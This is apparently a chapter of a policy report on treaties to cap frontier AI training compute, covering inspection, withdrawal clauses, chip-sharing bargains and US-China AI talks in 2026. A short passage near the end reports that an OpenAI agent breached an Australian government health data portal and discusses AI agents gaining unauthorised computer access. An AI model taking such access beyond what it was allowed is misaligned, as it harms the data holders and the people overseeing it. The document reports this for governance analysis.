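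Recruiting inspectors could be harder than under earlier treaties, because international inspectors reportedly earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would also need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

They also argue that AI is harder to inspect because chemical inspectors look for a forbidden substance, such as sarin, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This overstates the difference, because chemical inspectors also check quantities of ordinary industrial chemicals, and a limit on training compute is meant to give AI inspectors a similar quantity to check.

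### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that any such inspection would be acceptable. In 2023 they predicted "insurmountable challenges" for controls on AI. Signs of military use would be hidden in a system's source code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Armed forces and companies would also use AI in so many other products that this access would reveal too much. They suggested that agreements limit states' behavior instead of their possessions, but acknowledged that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

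They later proposed an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The cartel's members would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that change the technology so that inspectors can recognise military AI.

Under a limit on training compute, inspectors have to decide only whether someone trained a model with too many operations, not whether the model is military. Large training runs need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and fast connections, all of which leave physical evidence. Daley therefore thinks that frontier computing "sits uneasily" between missiles in silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, which is not.

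The concentrated supply of chips helps inspectors find AI clusters, but that alone does not take AI out of the dead zone. As with nuclear plants, finding a facility seldom reveals what goes on inside it. Training and inference use many of the same chips, buildings and staff, and in the worst case an operator could switch between them within hours. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, these are signs of low distinguishability.

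A treaty could, however, change how chips are connected. If inspectors kept groups of inference chips isolated, conversion would be slow and visible, because an operator would have to rebuild the data centre's network in view of the inspectors' cameras before starting a large run. Rockets had become easier to control in a similar way by the early 1970s.

Civilian and military computing would remain highly integrated. Daley notes that one cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who measures its use could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Governments could reduce what inspectors might learn by keeping AI chips separate from other computing, and military work separate from the sites that inspectors visit.

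But the treaty would then need a rule for the military sites. Exempting them would create a gap like the one for naval fuel in nuclear safeguards, possibly with a breakout time of hours. Any major army would find it difficult to accept a ban on large numbers of AI chips at these sites. Hardware that reports only the size of a training run might solve this problem, if rival armies trusted it.

Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected state check what the systems have disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Better analysis also makes monitoring data more revealing, which gives states a reason to share less. Opponents of an agreement can then use the remaining doubt about compliance to demand more access. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year under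 a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither side based its number on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Isolated inference chips and a reliable register might move AI computing into the disclosure-constraint zone, where states have often accepted restricted inspection. An article from NIPP, an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach, arguing that methods for counting and capping weapons do not suit a general-purpose capability and that the AI rivalry is a competition over industrial inputs. This is a strong objection to a treaty on military AI but a weaker one to a limit on computing, because chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them.

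### Expiry and exit

Inspection protects an agreement only while it is in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a cap on training compute might end. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty should lapse. Most focus on how a dissatisfied member can leave.

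A fixed expiry date is simple and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but it bears no relation to whether AI has become safer. Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal could use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development, so the treaty might have to restrict preparation as well. Companies and other interests could also concentrate their lobbying around the date. The temporary limits in the 2015 Iran deal had a similar flaw.

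His own proposal still sets a deadline of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A government that wanted the cap to end could reject every condition and then refuse an extension, so its companies would have the same reason to prepare.

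Members could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, as under Article X of the NPT. They would have to give four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier data centre in about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed.

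He assumes a cap close to the size of current frontier runs. Under the much lower MIRI limit, 1,000 H100-class chips could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days, and a site for 1,000 chips should take less time to build than a gigawatt data centre. The scenario also protects a member only from outsiders. Another member that decided to leave could keep its 100,000 inference chips and its staff throughout the notice period, switch to training on the day that period ended, and complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP about nine months after giving notice.

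Scher and colleagues are stricter and would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters under supervision and help the other parties confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. The European proposals that followed North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT did not go as far. They would have left civil nuclear equipment in place under safeguards.

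But a government that has decided to leave may not cooperate. Finke assumes that members could not shut down each other's chips. If so, a state that refused to remove its clusters would keep them unless others were willing to use sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues mention the alternative of placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

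## Who is bound and who benefits in AI agreements

Under the MIRI draft, a third country that hosted another state's chips would have no vote on their use. Whether governments in that position would find the treaty fair depends on whom it restricts and who benefits. No existing treaty limits frontier AI, but existing AI laws show whom governments are willing to restrict, and several proposals offer chips or models in return for restraint.

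### Rules for civilians, exclusions for armies

AI law mostly regulates products used by hospitals, banks and employers and leaves out armies, whereas the NPT bans a weapon and leaves civil industry free. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature the same year. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 also has a non-military mandate, though it assesses evidence rather than making rules.

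| | EU AI Act, Article 2 | Framework Convention, Article 3 | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes | Excludes national defence entirely | Covers only the non-military domain |
| National security | Excludes systems used exclusively for this purpose | Members need not apply the convention, but must still respect international law and democratic processes | No separate exclusion |
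| Research | Excludes work done before a system is sold or put into service, except tests in real-world conditions | Excludes systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Reviews existing research |

The official reasons for excluding military and national security uses concern legal authority. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act's preamble adds that public international law is the better framework for military AI because it already governs the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. At the UN, diplomats discuss autonomous weapons separately, mainly under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. The research exclusions are meant to protect scientific freedom and innovation.

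These reasons are legally sound, but they leave military AI to forums that have produced no binding rules specific to it. The laws of war apply to weapons that use AI and require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they do not provide for outside inspectors to test the software beforehand. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. They expect that if the major powers keep resisting binding rules, military AI will be governed as biological weapons are, with signed treaties, voluntary reports and no verification.

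Civil society groups objected to the national security exclusions while governments were negotiating both European texts. They feared that a government could avoid the rules on surveillance by calling it a security matter. The AI Act partly addresses this by excluding only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act covers the sale to the police. It also covers a military system that the police later borrow.

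This purpose test is harder to check than the one for chemical weapons, because inspectors can check quantities of chemicals, but one copy of a model can serve any number of purposes. The evidence that would settle a doubtful case is also likely to be secret.

The research exclusions matter more for frontier AI, because the danger MIRI describes could arise in a laboratory before anyone sells anything. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this concern. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. But these duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, so a company that trained and used such a model only outside the EU might have no duties under the Act.

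The military exclusions made these instruments easier to adopt, as the civil exemption did for the NPT. But they also exempt the users with the most power to do harm, which weakens the claim that the rules apply fairly. A limit on training compute would depart from this pattern because it would count computation the same way for companies and armies. Miotti's 2023 draft explicitly covered both.

Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states could regulate autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers. Their model is the process that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its organisers agreed on the goal before negotiations began, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no state had a veto, and included civil society groups. The convention has 111 signatories, and using these weapons now damages a government's reputation more than it did before, although the United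 States, Russia and China did not sign. This approach suits a weapon that many armies own. It would do much less to regulate frontier AI training, because the United States and China lead the field and could both refuse to join.

### Chips for Peace

Some proposals would encourage states to join by offering them a share of the technology, as Eisenhower did with Atoms for Peace. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition built around the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states that accept its terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would sell advanced chips only to states that regulate frontier AI properly.

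| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What members get | Subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, technical help or cash | Permission to import state-of-the-art AI chips in bulk |
| What they give up | Freedom to set weaker safety rules than the coalition's; the states that gain most from AI also pay for the benefits | Freedom to leave frontier training unregulated; chip owners accept tracking |
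| What outsiders lose | AI chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips |
| What stays free | Models that add little to large-scale risks | Training below a compute threshold, and nearly all ordinary chips |

Neither proposal would halt AI development. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, wants members to adopt common safety standards and enforce them through their own laws. An international body would inspect the results, and members would review one another. If tests showed that a model lacked capabilities relevant to a catastrophe, the coalition would leave it to national policy. This civilian-use exemption would depend on what a model can do, so nobody would need to judge its owner's intentions.

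O'Keefe concedes that developing countries have reason to doubt such offers, since some feel the IAEA's assistance fell short of its promises. He therefore wants the recipients to specify what benefits would attract them. Their needs differ, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

Sharing generously also creates a risk, because a member that received chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could leave the coalition and keep them, as North Korea kept its reactor. A supplier could avoid this by running the models in its own data centres and selling access, which it could cut off at any time. But that power would make the arrangement less attractive to recipients, whose hospitals and ministries would depend on a foreign government's goodwill for services they used every day.

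O'Keefe's plan also assumes that private companies do most frontier development and that governments regulate them in good faith. He acknowledges that states may be more lenient towards their own military projects or national champions. In that case a poor member could face strict rules while a rich one exempted its most dangerous work.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

In Belfield's plan, an agency and a trade rule support each other, as the IAEA and the NPT's export clause do. Governments would first require companies to report planned training runs above about $10^{26}$ FLOP, and might later demand risk assessments, stronger security and prior approval. An international agency would audit these national systems, and members would refuse large chip exports to any state that failed the audit until it complied.

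The trade rule would cover very few products. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. He thinks a useful register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Belfield argues that withholding chips would be effective because states cannot usefully stockpile them. New generations arrive so quickly that a company without them soon falls behind. This argument is convincing while frontier AI keeps advancing, but it would not hold under a treaty that froze training at a fixed level, because old chips would still be good enough to exceed the limit.

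Belfield admits that critics could object to his agreement, as they do to the NPT, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to qualify. China might see the plan as hostile, especially since Belfield expects the first members to be American allies. He replies that American export controls already cut China off from the best chips and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That is a fair point when the agreement is compared with the controls of 2024, but China would still have to trust American allies to judge its compliance honestly.

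### No obvious weapons-grade line

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author examined whether a bargain like Atoms for Peace could work for AI and concluded that it would be difficult because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. A government can offer reactors and specify that it is withholding bombs, but nobody can yet say at what point a general-purpose model becomes too dangerous to share, or reliably verify that an advanced model is safe.

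The difference between uranium enrichment and AI training is easy to exaggerate, because neither has a sharp line between civilian and military use. The NPT sets no enrichment ceiling, and Iran had done almost all the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium by the time it reached 60 per cent. But nuclear inspectors measure a physical quantity with a known relationship to a bomb, and the number of operations used to train an AI model has no such relationship to a weapon.

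Hatz and her co-author also argue that intense competition makes it hard for the leading countries and companies to credibly promise to put safety first. They add that restricting chips could deepen the division between rival blocs and even provoke an arms race. They therefore suggest if-then commitments that target dangerous capabilities instead of hardware.

In an if-then commitment, a developer or government names a danger in advance, such as a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It also chooses tests that would reveal the danger and decides what will happen if a model fails them, such as withholding the model until safeguards are ready or stopping its development. Development continues until a model fails a test. States could agree on the dangers without first agreeing on who may own which chips, so rivals and poorer countries could take part on the same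 terms.

The tests are the weak point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) objects that tests for known dangers cannot rule out failures nobody has thought of. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, when someone may be able to steal it. He proposes testing models during training as well as afterwards, which would give earlier warning but would still not reveal unforeseen dangers.

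If-then commitments also permit hedging. Without breaking a rule, a state could let its companies build up chips, staff and models to just below the agreed danger threshold. It would also have reason to argue for lenient tests. A limit on training compute instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to justify an exception to exceed the limit even if no one has shown that its model is dangerous.

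Compute thresholds and capability tests can support each other. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a compute threshold to trigger the pause, with broad capability tests to keep it up to date. If a new model matched an older one using a third of the training compute, regulators would know the threshold had become too lenient and could lower it. This seems safer than relying on either method alone, because more training would not be automatically allowed if the tests missed a danger. It would still require a margin for error, as the researchers acknowledge, because testing is still an immature science.

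### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Other critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three respects:

- AI is general-purpose. Nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb, while most uses of AI are likely to be commercial or to support armies in ways that are not themselves weapons.
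- AI has no input that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and anyone can copy a trained model.
- AI's strategic value rises gradually. Having one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas having a slightly worse AI model does not exclude a state from the benefits.

The article recommends standards bodies instead, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization or the US Food and Drug Administration. Governments could then adapt the institutions that already oversee medicine, banking or weapons testing.

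This is good advice for most uses of AI. No international inspectorate could sensibly supervise every chatbot, and an export cartel that tried to would do great economic damage. But a treaty need not cover AI in general. Belfield and Al Ramiah and colleagues want to restrict only very large training runs, which need expensive, visible equipment from a handful of suppliers. The many harmless uses of AI are therefore a reason for a broad exemption, but they don't show that the limit is misguided.

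Belfield adds that the supply chain for chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Smuggling weakens this reply more when the threshold is lower. By the formula used earlier for 100,000 chips, 1,000 smuggled chips would take nearly eight years to complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP but only 29 days for one of $10^{24}$. Occasional smuggling would therefore be tolerable under Belfield's threshold but serious under MIRI's.

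Standards bodies are limited by governments' incentives to comply. Airlines and governments both want planes to land safely, and a country with poor standards can lose access to foreign airports. But a government that believes it is winning a race to a decisive technology has less reason to follow a standard that slows it down. Belfield observes that the aviation body, unlike the IAEA, has no non-proliferation agreement behind it.

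The article's point about gradual value depends on how AI develops. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Readers who think superintelligence is unlikely will see little need for a nuclear-style limit, while those who expect it soon will think standards are too slow. The critics' most durable objection is that better training methods and new chip makers will gradually weaken suppliers' control. Belfield largely accepts this, saying his proposals would be much less compelling if progress no longer depended on ever more computing power.

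### How other governments might see a two-power council

MIRI proposes a council in which only the United States and China would have vetoes. No such council exists, so the nearest evidence of how governments would react to one is their reaction to American chip controls.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published its "AI diffusion rule", which divided the world into three groups for exports of chips and model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, but 17 of the EU's 27 members were not among them. On the day of the announcement, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply.

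The complaint came from allies and concerned access to chips, under a scheme that required little of them in return. Governments with weaker ties to Washington would have more reason to object. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, whose members include Brazil, India, South Africa, Indonesia and China, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and responsive to developing countries' needs. A council of two would be hard to reconcile with that position, including for China, which had endorsed the call.

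A later US export rule again showed how little control third countries have. The rule, announced on 16 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exports of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, except for companies headquartered in the United States. An American company in Malaysia can therefore import chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule has a security purpose, but because its exemption depends on nationality, governments in those five countries could reasonably take it as a sign of how Washington would use a veto.

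Four days later President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, the exemption will be worth much less to the host countries.

Some American policy advice would confirm their suspicions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended offering partners useful AI applications partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing. It also wanted safeguards to keep Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in computing power. A recipient could reasonably conclude that the offer of benefits was meant to keep it a customer. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China, meanwhile, is courting other countries with open-source AI. A government that can download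 a capable model has less to gain from promising restraint in return for access to one.

A serious argument for a two-power council is that the United States and China lead the field, so a treaty that either opposed would fail. Two parties can also decide faster than fifteen. The MIRI limits would bind both countries, unlike the NPT, which lets five members keep nuclear weapons while denying them to others. A country that fears falling further behind might welcome a treaty that stopped the leaders too. But the leaders would start with most of the chips and the best existing models, and they would decide who received exceptions.

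Other members could have a vote without the leaders losing their protection. The treaty could let the United States and China block a dangerous carve-out, but require a wider majority to refuse one that both considered safe. The council would be slower, but the two governments would find it harder to trade favours for their own companies. O'Keefe expects members of a chip coalition to want similar checks on the "unilateral impulses" of its strongest states.

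### How far governments have gone

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 24 September, before his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that he expected no moves towards AI guardrails and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

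The summit nevertheless produced an agreement to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Neither text limited training, chips or any kind of model.

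In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

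Countries outside the channel can also suffer such incidents. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. Nothing announced in September would require Washington or Beijing to warn a country in Australia's position.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out more specific aims for the US-China dialogue in a speech on 10 November, before the next summit. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Any joint if-then commitment would first require shared tests, but exchanging methods does not commit either side to act on the results.

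When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

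This agreement goes further than the one in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also covers military AI, which European AI law leaves out. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Bessent's two phrases also set different standards, since a rule for "major" actions would leave smaller ones to machines. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter version.

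On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a striking change from his position in September. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or enforcement. He also continued to support building data centres in the United States and said he wanted China to buy only older American chips. Both positions are compatible with a limit on the largest training runs, but they suggest that competition remains his priority.

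By late November 2026 the United States and China had a dialogue, a planned incident channel and a spoken understanding about military AI. They had not published a draft of any limit that an exemption could apply to. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
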